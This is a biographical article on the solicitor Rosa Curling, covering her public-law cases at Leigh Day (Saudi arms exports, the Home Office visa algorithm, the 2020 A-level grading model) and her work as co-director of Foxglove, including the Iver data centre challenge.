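# Rosa Curling: From Human Rights Solicitor at Leigh Day to Co-Director of Foxglove

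## Legal training and human rights cases at Leigh Day

Rosa Curling is an English solicitor who works in human rights and public law, which governs how public bodies may use their powers. She and Martha Dark are co-executive directors of Foxglove, a London non-profit that litigates and campaigns against the misuse of technology by governments and companies. According to Foxglove's *Rosa Curling, Director*, she directs its casework. She previously spent about fifteen years at the London law firm Leigh Day.

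The fullest account of Curling's training is the Danish Parliament's *Rosa Curling*, a copy of her Leigh Day profile from about March 2018 in the papers of the parliament's foreign affairs committee. She took a BA in anthropology and a master's in human rights, then worked for ChildLine, the British Institute of Human Rights, Liberty, the European Roma Rights Centre and other charities. She joined Leigh Day as a trainee in 2005, qualified as a solicitor in 2007 and was still an associate solicitor there in 2018. The profile names no university. The date she left the firm can only be inferred. Leigh Day named her as a client's solicitor in late October 2020, and Companies House's *Foxglove Legal Community Interest Company* gives 3 March 2021 as the date of her current appointment as a Foxglove director.

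Curling told the Law Gazette in an interview that she went into law because the rights of vulnerable people were under threat "in the name of austerity and national security". She said her worst moment in the job was when a client died shortly after giving birth to twins, while the lawyers were still fighting a refusal of priority medical treatment.

The 2018 profile lists cases ranging from bus cuts in Cambridgeshire to CIA drone strikes in Pakistan. Curling acted for more than 80 people at the public inquiry into standards of care at Stafford Hospital, and for a former undercover officer turned whistleblower at the inquiry into undercover policing. The list is weak evidence of how much of the work on each case was hers. Its first entry is a House of Lords ruling against the use of evidence obtained by torture, from December 2005, when Curling was a new trainee. Leigh Day wrote only that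 it "challenged" the tax authority's decision to let Goldman Sachs off £20 million, a claim the High Court rejected in 2013. WWF and the campaign group Corner House sued over a request for UK government support for an energy project that threatened the habitat of the western Pacific grey whale. That claim got its result without a judgment when the company behind the project withdrew the request a few months later.

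Foxglove also says Curling made the shortlists for two awards, Public Law Solicitor of the Year and Human Rights Lawyer of the Year. She chairs the board of Shadow World Investigations, which looks into corruption in the arms trade, and sits on the board of Videre Est Credere, which helps activists film human rights abuses.

### How a judicial review works

Much of this work took the form of judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was wise. The Court of Appeal judgment in *Campaign Against Arms Trade v Secretary of State for International Trade* (Etherton, Irwin and Singh, 2019) describes judicial review, quoting an earlier ruling, as "not an appeal against governmental decisions on their merits".

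A judicial review begins with a pre-action letter, which sets out the proposed claim and gives the public body a chance to concede before the claimant files anything. Leigh Day's *Proposed Claim for Judicial Review* (2020), a letter to the trade secretary with Curling's email address at its head, is a good example. In thirteen pages the firm identifies the decision and its date, gives five grounds for calling it unlawful, lists the figures and internal documents it wants to see, and asks for a reply within a week. The request for documents matters because a claimant at this stage often has little idea how officials reached their decision.

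If the public body refuses to change its position, the claimant files the claim, and a judge gives permission for it to proceed only if the case is arguable. Claims that get permission go to a full hearing, where the judges work mainly from documents and written witness statements and listen to legal argument.

A claimant who wins may get a quashing order, which cancels the decision in law, so the public body must take it again or drop it. The court can also forbid a public body to do something or compel it to act. Judges do not normally take the decision themselves, so a minister who loses can follow the correct steps and reach the same decision again.

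The other risk is financial. The loser normally pays the winner's legal costs as well as its own, which can be enough to deter a small charity from suing. A judge can cap the costs in some public interest cases, but only once the court has given the claim permission to proceed.

A solicitor advises the client, gathers the evidence, writes the letters and runs the case, but usually instructs a barrister to argue it in court. When Etherton and his colleagues heard the arms case, the barristers Martin Chamberlain and Conor McCarthy argued for the claimant, and the judgment lists the solicitors only as Leigh Day. The firm's correspondence and press statements show Curling's part in the case, as she spoke for the client in them from January 2016 to October 2020.

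### The challenge to arms exports

In March 2015 a Saudi-led coalition began a bombing campaign in Yemen in support of the country's president against Houthi rebels, and Saudi forces used British-supplied arms in it. Under the UK's export criteria, ministers must refuse a licence if they see a "clear risk" that the buyer "might" use the items in a serious violation of international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war. The words "clear risk" and "might" together set a fairly low bar for refusal, because nobody has to show that the buyer will misuse the weapons.

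Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, believed that the sales failed this test. Leigh Day's *Letter before action sent* (2016) describes the first step, a letter that gave the government 14 days to say whether it would suspend existing licences and stop granting new ones until it had carried out a full review. Curling said she could see "no credible basis" on which the exports could lawfully continue. (The Court of Appeal's judgment dates the claim form 9 December 2015, but this is probably a mistake, because that is the date of the decision under challenge, Leigh Day announced the letter a month later, and the detailed grounds are from March 2016.) CAAT asked for three orders, to quash the decision to keep licensing, to forbid new licences pending a lawful review, and to compel the minister to suspend existing ones.

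The claim got permission to proceed in June 2016, and two judges of the Divisional Court, a High Court bench for weightier cases, heard it in February 2017. Part of the hearing was secret. Special advocates, who are security-cleared barristers, argued CAAT's side on the classified evidence, and the rules barred them from discussing that evidence with CAAT or its solicitors. Curling therefore could not read some of the evidence in the case she was running or, later, some of the judgment.

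CAAT lost, for reasons set out in the court's press summary, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Campaign Against The Arms Trade v Secretary of State for International Trade* (2017). The judges accepted that reports from the UN and charities were "a substantial body of evidence" of serious breaches by the coalition. But the Ministry of Defence had more information, including data from coalition jets, high-resolution imagery and assessments of bomb damage. It also had close contacts with the Saudi military and was training Saudi forces in the law of targeting. Officials had called the decision "finely balanced", and CAAT suggested that this made it easier for a court to intervene. The judges held instead that a court without the experts' knowledge should be more cautious when the experts find a question close.

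The Divisional Court also ruled that the minister had no duty to work out, for every reported strike, how likely it was that the coalition had broken the law. CAAT later told the Court of Appeal that it had never argued for such a duty, only that the government had not assessed any of the strikes in this way and so could not say whether there was a pattern.

On 20 June 2019 the Court of Appeal agreed. The Ministry of Defence kept a database of alleged violations called the Tracker. Its first version had a box for each incident headed "IHL breach?" (IHL is international humanitarian law), but officials never filled it in, and later versions dropped it. The secret evidence indicated a decision or change of position in early 2016 not to assess past violations, but the court found no document explaining why. The government argued that such assessments would be inappropriate, which was hard to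 reconcile with its other argument, that it could judge events in Yemen far better than the UN or the charities could.

The judges' most important reason was that past violations mattered to the assessment of future risk. The government relied on British training and Saudi assurances to show that the risk was under control. If the coalition had kept breaking the law despite these, they were not working, and the only way to find out was to look at what had happened. It might be impossible to establish whether some incidents had broken the law, but "at least the attempt had to be made". Going ahead without trying was irrational and therefore unlawful.

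That was the only ground CAAT won. It had also argued that the minister had to ask whether Saudi Arabia had laws against war crimes, ways of holding its soldiers to account and courts able to try them. The judges held that a rational minister could concentrate on other things. They also rejected the argument that the government had confused "serious violations" with war crimes, and declined to define the term. They sent the licensing decisions back to the minister, warning that a finding of past violations would not settle the question of future risk. In UK Human Rights Blog's *Sale of arms to Saudi Arabia* (2019), the barrister Dominic Ruck Keene pointed out that press reports of "unlawful" arms sales were technically correct but easy to misread, because the court had not said what the right answer was.

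### What happened to the exports

According to Foxglove's profile, Curling's legal wins "have blocked the export of weapons to Saudi Arabia". They blocked new licences for just over a year but did not stop exports under existing licences.

The block began on the day of the ruling, when the trade secretary gave the court an undertaking not to grant new licences for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen. Ministers then asked for a stay, which would have let licensing continue while they reconsidered, but the judges refused. CAAT's *Court of Appeal upholds ban on future arms sales to Saudi Arabia* put the number of applications affected by the ban at 57. The court also gave both sides permission to appeal to the Supreme Court, CAAT on the grounds it had lost.

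Shipments under older licences continued, according to Leigh Day's *Campaign Against Arms Trade considers legal move* (2020). On the day of the judgment, Curling had said in Leigh Day's *Court of Appeal finds Government broke law over Saudi Arabia arms sales* (2019) that the government must stop granting new licences and reconsider whether to suspend the existing ones.

In September 2019 the new trade secretary, Elizabeth Truss, apologised to the court and to Parliament for licences that her department had issued in error (Truss, 2019, *Arms and Military Equipment Exports to Saudi Arabia*). Three of them broke the undertaking to the court. One was for a single £200 air cooler for a military vehicle. Another was for £435,450 of radio spares for the Saudi army, and the exporter had already shipped £261,450 of them. The third, for the repair of equipment that jams roadside bombs, had not yet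 been used. Two more licences, for the United Arab Emirates navy and for Jordan, broke a wider promise to Parliament about the rest of the coalition. The Foreign Office had learned on 18 June that some Saudi ground troops were in Yemen, but had not told the licensing officials.

The ban ended on 7 July 2020. In *Trade Update*, Truss (2020) announced that officials had reviewed every credible allegation involving fixed-wing aircraft. They treated each "possible" breach as real, then looked for patterns and found none. She said the breaches had happened "at different times, in different circumstances and for different reasons", and were "isolated incidents". She concluded that there was no clear risk, so licensing would resume and the government would drop its Supreme Court appeal.

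The 2019 judgment had left this outcome open, and Leigh Day challenged the reasoning behind it. The firm argued in its pre-action letter of September 2020 that the government could not distinguish a pattern from a run of accidents by asking only whether each breach was "possible", without considering how likely or grave it was. It objected that the government had considered only air strikes by fixed-wing aircraft. It also found the government's "small number" of possible breaches hard to believe. The minister had acknowledged large gaps in what she knew about Saudi operations, and such gaps should make more incidents "possible", not fewer. The letter seems to me the most persuasive document on CAAT's side of the dispute, but a court would need much more to find that a minister had acted irrationally.

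CAAT filed its second claim in late October 2020, and Leigh Day's *CAAT challenges renewal of exports licences for arms sales* (2020) still names Curling as its solicitor. She had left the firm by the time a judge gave permission for the claim the following April, and Leigh Day's *Campaign Against Arms Trade granted permission to challenge Saudi Arabia arms sales* (2021) names her former colleagues Waleed Sheikh and Erin Alcock instead. The High Court heard the claim early in 2023 and dismissed it on 6 June. CAAT took advice and decided not to appeal.

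The Export Control Joint Unit's *Notices to exporters 2023/10* (2023) confirms that officials would keep using the assessment method the government devised to comply with the 2019 ruling. Curling's side won a lasting change in how the government decides on licences and an incomplete, year-long pause in new ones, which is less than "blocked" implies.

### The other four claims

Foxglove credits Curling with four more results, and names no case for any of them. The 2018 profile supplies three.

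The claim that she "kept NHS hospital services open" matches the Save Lewisham Hospital Campaign's case against the health secretary and is well supported. The High Court ruled in 2013 that the health secretary had acted unlawfully in deciding to close and downgrade services at the south London hospital, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal that October. Lewisham kept its services, although Parliament widened the health secretary's powers in 2014, which limited the ruling's value to other hospitals.

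The profile lists welfare benefits as one of Curling's fields but names no case on the "bedroom tax", a cut in housing benefit for social tenants with a spare room. The claim that she "curbed" the policy's reach therefore relies on Foxglove's own account.

Curling's surveillance cases had mixed results. Her clients included Abdel Hakim Belhadj, a Libyan dissident, the politicians Caroline Lucas and Jenny Jones, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. In Belhadj's case, the government conceded in 2015 that its rules on intercepting confidential exchanges between lawyers and clients had been unlawful. Lucas and Jones lost later that year, when the tribunal that hears complaints against the intelligence agencies held that the old convention against tapping MPs' phones had no legal force. The Bureau won at the European Court of Human Rights in 2018, and again before its Grand Chamber in 2021,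 over the weak protection of journalists' confidential material, but the court did not outlaw bulk interception itself.

The last claim, that Curling "forced the UK to admit more unaccompanied child refugees", refers to a case the charity Help Refugees brought over the Dubs amendment, a 2016 law under which Britain was to take in children from elsewhere in Europe. The original proposal was for 3,000 children, but the government settled on 480. Help Refugees lost in the High Court in 2017. Curling told the Law Gazette that the litigation had still produced 130 extra places and an agreement that these children would come on top of those arriving under EU law. The government conceded both without a court order. In 2018 the Court of Appeal upheld the way ministers had arrived at the number, but ruled that the Home Office had treated children unfairly by rejecting them without adequate reasons.

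## The founding of Foxglove and the 2020 challenge to the A-level grading algorithm

Foxglove began in June 2019 with three directors, Cori Crider, Martha Dark and Rosa Curling. Companies House lists all three from 14 June. Crider and Dark had worked together at Reprieve, a charity that represents victims of extreme human rights abuses. They started discussing a new organisation in January 2019, according to Welcome to the Jungle's interview with Crider, *This is how power is now exercised* (2020).

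Crider is an American lawyer who spent twelve years at Reprieve, where she led a team representing Guantánamo detainees and survivors of drone strikes (Foxglove's *Cori Crider* outlines her career). The drone cases turned her towards technology. In 2014, while she was interviewing families in Yemen who had lost relatives to American drones, leaked documents showed that the US often did not know whom it had killed. It had chosen its targets by how a mobile phone behaved. Crider's last case at Reprieve ended in May 2018, when the prime minister, Theresa May, apologised for Britain's part in the kidnap of a Libyan couple. Curling had represented the husband, Abdel Hakim Belhadj, over the surveillance of his lawyers.

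Foxglove's *Martha Dark, Director* records that Dark had been head of operations at Reprieve and chief operating officer of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. Crider said in the interview that all she ever did was see problems, while Dark would come up with twenty things to do about them. Unlike either of them, Curling had a practising certificate as an English solicitor and more than a decade's experience of suing the British government. English law lets only authorised lawyers conduct court cases, so an organisation that meant to sue ministers needed someone like her, either on its staff or hired from outside.

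The decision to litigate came partly from irritation. Crider told Novara Media in late 2020 that she had sat through conferences on digital ethics, many of them led by technology executives, and come away thinking "someone just needs to sue these people". Litigation was also a practical way to get information. The government felt able to ignore requests under the Freedom of Information Act, she said, but had a duty to disclose evidence in a judicial review. A claimant could therefore learn how a secret system worked even if the case never reached a judgment.

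### Curling's move from Leigh Day

Foxglove counts Curling as a founder, and so does Dark, who said in European AI Fund's *Interview with Martha Dark, Foxglove* that "Cori, Rosa and I founded Foxglove in 2019". But Curling resigned as a director on 19 July 2019, after only five weeks, and did not return to the board until 3 March 2021. Novara Media named only Crider and Dark as founders, as did Anderson (2021) in *NHS faces legal action over Palantir contract*. These accounts are consistent, because Curling helped to set Foxglove up and the other two then ran it while she carried on at Leigh Day. In August 2020 Foxglove was still telling supporters that it had two staff.

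During this period Curling acted as a Leigh Day solicitor in cases that Foxglove supported. Foxglove investigated, raised money and ran the publicity, while Leigh Day represented the client and instructed the barristers. In the firm's press statements on the A-level case, Crider spoke for Foxglove and Curling for Leigh Day. Leigh Day did not mention in either statement that Curling had been one of Foxglove's first directors.

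Curling moved to Foxglove sometime between the end of October 2020 and 1 March 2021. Public Law Project's *Judicial Review Trends and Forecasts 2020* (2020) lists her as "Rosa Curling, Leigh Day", chairing a conference session on 14 October 2020, and lists Crider as leading Foxglove's casework. Leigh Day was still naming her as the solicitor for Campaign Against Arms Trade at the end of that month. Anderson's article of 1 March 2021, published two days before her formal return to the board, describes her as a Foxglove director and a consulting solicitor at another law firm, Scott-Moncrieff & Associates. By then she was acting for the news site openDemocracy in its claim over a later NHS contract with the US data company Palantir. Her work on Foxglove's cases in the summer of 2020 was therefore done from outside the organisation, as the client's solicitor.

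### The NHS contracts and the visa algorithm

Foxglove got its first result in June 2020, over the NHS Covid-19 data store, which combined health data from many sources to track the epidemic. The government announced the project on 28 March and named several private companies that would help build it. Foxglove requested the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act on 3 April, but officials did not release them, saying they were weighing the public interest against the companies' commercial interests. Foxglove and openDemocracy threatened to sue, and the government released the contracts on 5 June, hours before the two organisations were due to file their claim. Foxglove's *BREAKTHROUGH* gives these dates.

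The documents showed that companies including Palantir and Faculty, a London artificial intelligence firm, had originally received intellectual property rights in what they built, and could train their models on the work and profit from it. Faculty's fee was more than £1 million. openDemocracy's *Under pressure, UK government releases NHS COVID data deals with big tech* reported that government lawyers said an amendment had since fixed the problem in Faculty's contract, but did not release the amendment. Officials made the change after Foxglove's first request for information, so the request may have prompted it. Neither organisation's account of the dispute mentions Curling.

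She did act in the next case, against an algorithm that the Home Office had used since 2015 to sort visa applications. The client was the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity. The "streaming tool", which Dark called little more than a "fancy flowchart", rated each application red, amber or green for risk, and the Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities that got a red rating automatically. Officials scrutinised those applications more closely, took longer over them and were much more likely to refuse them, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020).

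The Home Office said that the tool only sorted applications and that human caseworkers made every decision. JCWI argued that the colour influenced those decisions, because caseworkers would approach a red file expecting to find something wrong. The tool also had a feedback loop. A high refusal rate counted as a reason to keep a nationality on the list, and being on the list made further refusals more likely. JCWI said that this was irrational, and that sorting people by nationality was direct race discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. The discrimination argument was strong but not certain to win, because the Act lets ministers authorise some discrimination by nationality in immigration decisions.

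*Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) reported that JCWI and Foxglove launched the challenge in October 2019 and filed the claim in June 2020. In a letter of 3 August, quoted in *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2020), the government's lawyers said the Home Office would stop using the tool from 7 August, "pending a redesign of the process". The Home Office also promised to assess any replacement for its effects on equality and data protection, and to disclose the assessments.

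Monckton Chambers, where two of JCWI's barristers worked, names Curling and Erin Alcock as the solicitors who instructed them. Digital Freedom Fund (2020), which paid for the pre-action letter and the litigation, lists Curling and another Leigh Day lawyer, Anna Dews. The fund thought press coverage had probably influenced the Home Office as well. Foxglove calls the case the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm in *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*. That is fair if success means getting what the client asked for. But no judge decided whether the tool was discriminatory, so the case left later claimants no ruling to rely on.

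### How Ofqual's model set grades

The pandemic also closed schools and cancelled that summer's A-levels, the exams most English students need to get into university. On 3 April 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, told schools to submit a "centre assessment grade" for each student in each subject, which teachers would predict from classwork, earlier exams and other evidence. Schools also had to rank the students in each subject from strongest to weakest.

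Ofqual then put the predictions through a statistical model. Where a school had more than 15 students taking a subject, the model worked out a spread of grades for the class, mainly from the school's results in that subject over the previous three years, and gave them out in rank order without using the predicted grades. In classes of five or fewer, students got the grades their teachers had predicted. In classes of six to 15, the model combined the two methods.

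Suppose that a comprehensive school enters 20 students for chemistry, and that nobody there has got an A in chemistry for the past three years. A typical class of 20 has ended up with four Bs, eight Cs, six Ds and two Es. This year the school has an exceptional student, Maya. Her teachers predict an A and rank her first. The model has no A to give, so Maya gets a B, and she would have got a B however good her work was. If Maya also takes further maths in a class of four, her predicted A stands. (The real model shifted a school's grades up or down if the year group had done better or worse in earlier exams than its predecessors, but one outstanding student in 20 would not have moved them much.)

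When the results came out on 13 August, around 40 per cent of grades were lower than teachers had predicted. The exemption for small classes mostly helped private schools, where such classes are more common. The number of students with an A or A* at independent schools rose by 4.7 per cent from 2019, according to Leigh Day's *Law firm threatening legal action over A-level grades* (2020). State schools had a considerably smaller rise, and further education colleges had none.

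Ofqual adjusted the predictions partly because ministers had told it to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years. The predictions would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter to well over a third. Some schools had also been more generous than others, so accepting every prediction would have penalised students whose teachers had been strict. Ofqual said it had checked the results for bias between groups of students and found none that the model introduced. For the small classes, the past results of three or four students a year are too few to predict anything.

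This is a good case for adjusting the totals but a much weaker defence of Maya's B, because a model can produce accurate national results and still give a student a grade that has little to do with their work. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, had said in April that schools were "best placed to judge the likely performance of their students".

### The legal letters

Curling's client was Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old at a comprehensive school in Ealing, west London, who had started a petition against the model. His own results were good, and he brought the case for other students. The lawyers first wrote to Ofqual on 12 August, the day before the results. They wanted a free appeal route and more weight for teachers' grades, according to Foxglove's press release in Statewatch's *UK* (2020). The formal pre-action letter followed on Friday 14 August. Curling instructed three barristers,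 David Wolfe, Estelle Dehon and Ciar McAndrew, and the whole team worked on the grounds.

They argued first that Ofqual had exceeded its statutory powers. The law requires Ofqual to ensure that qualifications "give a reliable indication of knowledge, skills and understanding", and in their view a grade based on older students' results did not do this. Ofqual could have replied that the same law also requires grades to show a consistent standard from year to year, which the model was meant to achieve.

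Public bodies must also take relevant matters into account and disregard irrelevant ones. The lawyers argued that, for a large number of students, the model left out the teacher's prediction and used the school's history. They also argued that the results were irrational. In their example, a student predicted an A in both maths and further maths gets a B in maths because the class is large, and an A in further maths because the class is small. Ofqual had a statistical reason for treating the two classes differently, but it would have been hard to explain to that student, or to a judge, why the two grades measured the same kind of thing. The letter also complained, on procedural grounds, that the model was very different from the one Ofqual had announced after its public consultation.

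The data protection argument was newer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that then applied in Britain, required organisations to use personal data fairly and accurately. It also restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects. The lawyers said that Ofqual was profiling students by the school they attended. It is debatable whether the grading was fully automated, since teachers had supplied the rankings, but the duty of fairness applied either way.

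Finally, they argued that the model was discriminatory. A school's past results reflect the disadvantages its past students faced, and the model passed these on to the next year group, as Cornerstone Barristers' *U-turn on A-level algorithm in wake of JR threats* (2020) explains. Dehon, who worked at Cornerstone, said that students with legally protected characteristics such as disability fared worse. Proving this would have required evidence about particular groups, and Ofqual's analysis suggested otherwise.

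On Saturday 15 August a new appeals policy was published and withdrawn on the same day. On Sunday Leigh Day wrote to Ofqual again to ask for the documents behind it, and Curling called on the government to let the teachers' grades stand. At 4pm on Monday the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, did so. Students would get the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's, according to Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual’s exam algorithm* (2020).

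### What the letter contributed

According to Cornerstone, the government was "less than 24 hours away" from a claim, but nobody filed one and no court ruled on any of the grounds. Foxglove's *We put a stop to the A Level grading algorithm!* says that Foxglove and Parfitt-Ford had "launched legal proceedings". Strictly speaking, this is wrong, because they had sent only a pre-action letter.

Novara Media went further and attributed the U-turn to what Foxglove had learned about the model through judicial review. This is unlikely, because the government gave way only three days after the pre-action letter, and two of those days were a weekend. Foxglove had also described the model's main faults in its press release of 12 August, using information that Ofqual had already made public.

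Ministers were also under heavy pressure from elsewhere. On 11 August, before the lawyers had sent Ofqual anything, Scotland dropped a similar system that had lowered about a quarter of grades. That left English ministers defending a method the Scottish government had just apologised for. Students were chanting obscenities about the algorithm outside government offices in Whitehall, and Parfitt-Ford's petition passed 250,000 signatures. Conservative MPs were complaining, and Wales and Northern Ireland abandoned their own standardised grades on the same Monday. The Good Law Project, another non-profit that brings public interest cases, was preparing its own claim against Ofqual, so ministers would have faced litigation even without Parfitt-Ford.

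The U-turn would probably have come without Curling's letter, but the letter gave the government a deadline and the prospect of having to justify the model line by line before a judge while students were losing university places. This may have brought the decision forward by some days, which mattered because universities were filling their courses that week, but nothing on the public record proves it. Foxglove credited "judicial review threats, mass petitions and national disgust". In Leigh Day's *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading* (2020), Curling credited "the courage and tenacity of students such as Curtis" and said the delay had caused thousands of students needless distress. Her colleague Tina Patel was looking into a group claim for students who had lost places or sponsorship in the days before the U-turn.

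### Facebook's content moderators

Foxglove's other early work was against companies. In July 2019, a month after it started, Crider met a former Facebook content moderator, one of the thousands of people who watch violent and abusive posts to decide whether the platform should remove them. Most work for outsourcing firms under strict secrecy agreements, and some develop post-traumatic stress disorder. Crider saw a gap, because press exposés of their conditions had not led to any sustained campaign by unions or human rights groups. Dark said that the founders also thought organised technology workers could check the platforms' power from within. That December, Foxglove engaged solicitors to sue Facebook and the outsourcing company CPL in Ireland's High Court on behalf of traumatised moderators. *Profile of lawyer and activist Cori Crider who is suing Facebook* (Siddons, 2021), a Guardian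 article, centres on this case. Foxglove later supported Daniel Motaung, a former moderator who sued Facebook and its contractor Sama in Kenya with the Kenyan lawyer Mercy Mutemi. It also backed 185 moderators challenging a mass dismissal there. Kenyan judges rejected an appeal by Facebook's owner, Meta, and cleared their case for trial. Crider is the founder most visible in the early moderator work. Curling's public part came later, in February 2023, when she and Rebecca Hamilton wrote an article for the website Just Security about legal challenges to Facebook from outside the US and Europe.

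## Co-executive director and the legal challenge to the Iver data centre

Cori Crider stepped down as a Foxglove director in September 2024, after five years, and took up a fellowship on antimonopoly policy. Martha Dark and Curling carried on as co-executive directors. According to Foxglove, Crider had co-directed the legal work and led on communications, so her departure left Curling directing the casework alone. Dark directs campaigns, resources and daily operations. Curling was still co-executive director in September 2026, according to *Activists Appeal Cape Town Data Centre Approval* (Broughton, 2026).

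Foxglove is funded by donations and grants. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Tech Worker Justice Lab* records a $460,000 grant, approved in October 2025 for work from January 2025 to December 2026. It was for Foxglove's work on labour rights in the technology industry, not planning law. For the Iver case, Foxglove and its partner, the environmental charity Global Action Plan, asked the public for donations. By January 2026, more than 900 people had given over £22,500.

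### The site and the approval

Greystoke, a property developer, wants to build a hyperscale (very large) data centre on a former landfill at Woodlands Park in Iver, Buckinghamshire. It would need 90 megawatts of power. The land is in the Green Belt, the ring of countryside around London where planning policy restricts building.

Buckinghamshire Council refused Greystoke's first application in September 2022, and a Conservative minister dismissed the appeal in October 2023. Greystoke applied again in March 2024, for a slightly larger scheme of 72,000 square metres, and the council refused that in June. Labour won the general election a month later. The new ministers took over the second appeal and granted outline permission on 9 July 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government ‘blindly accepted’ Iver datacentre environmental assurances, it is claimed*. The housing minister, Matthew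 Pennycook, made the decision on behalf of Angela Rayner, then housing secretary and deputy prime minister. It was the third time in eight months that the government had approved a large data centre in the Green Belt after a council refused it.

The case for the site was mainly economic. The planning inspector who recommended approval wrote that the scheme "sits at the very heart" of the government's growth objectives and would bring in £1 billion of investment (Parke 2026, *Government concedes it wrongly granted planning permission for Iver data centre*). Pennycook accepted that the buildings might harm the landscape but thought the need for data centres outweighed this. Greystoke told the BBC that the site "meets a vital national need" and would have solar panels and heat pumps (BBC, *Government faces legal challenge over data centre*). Neither Greystoke's statement nor the inspector's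 quoted remarks included a jobs figure, and data centres usually employ few people once they are built.

Foxglove had opposed the scheme before ministers approved it. In December 2024 Dark addressed the public inquiry into the appeal (Dark, 2024, *Statement on behalf of Foxglove and Global Action Plan*). She went through Greystoke's energy statement line by line. Greystoke had promised enough renewable energy to cover the "regulated demand" of the buildings' administrative functions, such as heating and lighting. Dark asked whether that included running and cooling the servers, which use most of the power in a data centre. For the rest of the power, Greystoke said only that it understood the eventual operator would sign up to an industry pledge on clean electricity. But Greystoke would not be running the site, and nothing obliged the operator to keep the promise. Dark told the inspector to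 give such commitments no weight unless planning conditions or legal obligations made them binding. Thirteen months later the government conceded the case on nearly the same point.

### The claim under section 288

Foxglove and Global Action Plan filed their claim in August 2025 under section 288 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990. Global Action Plan (2025) called it a "planning statutory review", a better term than Foxglove's "Planning Appeal", which is misleading because the court could not reconsider whether the data centre was a good idea.

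Section 288 is the route for challenging a minister's decision on a planning appeal, and in most respects it works like an ordinary judicial review. The differences are in the deadline and the remedy. A claimant has six weeks and a judge cannot extend them, whereas a judge in an ordinary judicial review has some discretion over late claims. The court's main power is to quash the decision. It cannot also order the minister to act, as Campaign Against Arms Trade had asked the judges to do in the arms case. (The deadline also helps to settle a conflict over dates. Parke puts the approval in April 2025, but a claim filed in August would then have been months late.)

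At Leigh Day, Curling had been the solicitor and had spoken for other people's organisations. In this case her own organisation was the client and she was its spokesperson, while Rowan Smith of Leigh Day acted as solicitor. David Wolfe, one of the barristers she had instructed over the A-level algorithm, argued the case in court. As head of casework, Curling presumably had a large say in the decision to sue, but there is no public record of her taking any particular step in the litigation.

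The claim was mainly about the lack of an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of a project's likely significant effects on the environment. Where an EIA is required, the developer must produce it, and the public can comment on it, before anyone grants permission. Some kinds of project always need one. For others, the planning authority first makes a preliminary judgment, called "screening", on whether significant effects are likely. Officials may take into account measures that would reduce the harm, but the law firm Gowling WLG advises that these should count only if they are clearly defined and legally enforceable. Otherwise a developer could avoid an EIA by promising to buy clean power and then not doing so.

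At Iver, the council, the inspector and the government all concluded that no environmental impact assessment (EIA) was necessary. Greystoke said it would cool the servers with air, using very little water, and that the site would not harm local electricity supplies. Larger data centres nearby had also gone ahead without an assessment. But at full load all year, the 90-megawatt site would use nearly 790 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 290,000 typical British homes. Without an EIA, nobody had to work out where that power would come from, how much carbon dioxide generating it would emit, or whether the promised savings were realistic.

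According to Leigh Day's *Legal challenge launched over government approval of Buckinghamshire hyperscale data centre* (2025), the pre-action letter also accused the minister of ignoring the site's water and electricity needs. It called the credit given to the scheme's climate benefits irrational because the renewable energy commitments covered only a fraction of its power use. Foxglove also found that the minister appeared to have mistakenly accepted that "Iver Power Station" would supply the site directly. Iver has only a substation, which connects users to the grid and does not generate electricity.

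### Curling's claim about electricity prices

Curling pointed to the substation and said local people would be competing with the data centre for power, "which as we've seen in the States, usually means sky-high prices".

This is her weakest argument against the Iver site. Data centre growth has pushed up the cost of generating capacity in parts of the United States, and households there pay some of it. But Britain has a single wholesale electricity price, so a data centre in Iver would not make power more expensive there than in Newcastle. One site would not move the national price much either. Going by the figures in Foxglove's *Andy Burnham*, a petition page addressed to the politician, 90 megawatts is about 0.2 per cent of the country's peak winter demand.

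The argument is stronger for data centres as a whole. According to the same page, around 315 of them are waiting to connect to the grid, with a combined demand of 73 gigawatts, almost twice the winter peak. If even a quarter of that were built, the extra demand could well raise prices for everyone. Curling said in April 2026 that the sites in the planning system would double the country's electricity use if built, which is the right order of magnitude. They may not all be built, though. Developers often apply for more capacity than they will ever use, and Foxglove itself suspected a "speculation bubble".

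Local competition for power has caused delays more than higher bills. Dark told the inquiry that a shortage of grid capacity had blocked new housing in three west London boroughs in 2022, and that the Greater London Authority had named data centres as a key cause. Curling made the same point in August 2026 (Hegarty, 2026, *Foxglove comment on UK Green Party’s call*). She was more careful about prices this time, saying only that higher demand "risks driving up costs for households".

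### What the government conceded

By January 2026 Rayner had resigned and Steve Reed was housing secretary. On 19 January, three days before the court was due to decide whether the claim could proceed, the government's lawyers wrote to the claimants. The lawyers accepted that the decision contained a "serious logical error", that the claim was arguable and that the planning permission should be quashed.

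The reasoning in the letter, which Computer Weekly quotes at length, is narrow. The government had decided that the project did not need an EIA partly because of the measures in Greystoke's energy and sustainability statements. It then granted a permission that did not secure all of those measures, which left Greystoke free to drop the rest. Its reasons for not requiring an EIA were therefore inadequate.

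The Supreme Court's judgment in *CG Fry*, a separate dispute about a housing development, helped to bring this about. It came in October 2025, two months after Foxglove filed its claim. An outline permission approves a project in principle and leaves the details, known as reserved matters, for later. Ministers had assumed that the missing measures could wait until then. Matthew Tucker of the law firm Burges Salmon explains in *Data centres* that after the ruling the government accepted it could no longer rely on securing them at that stage.

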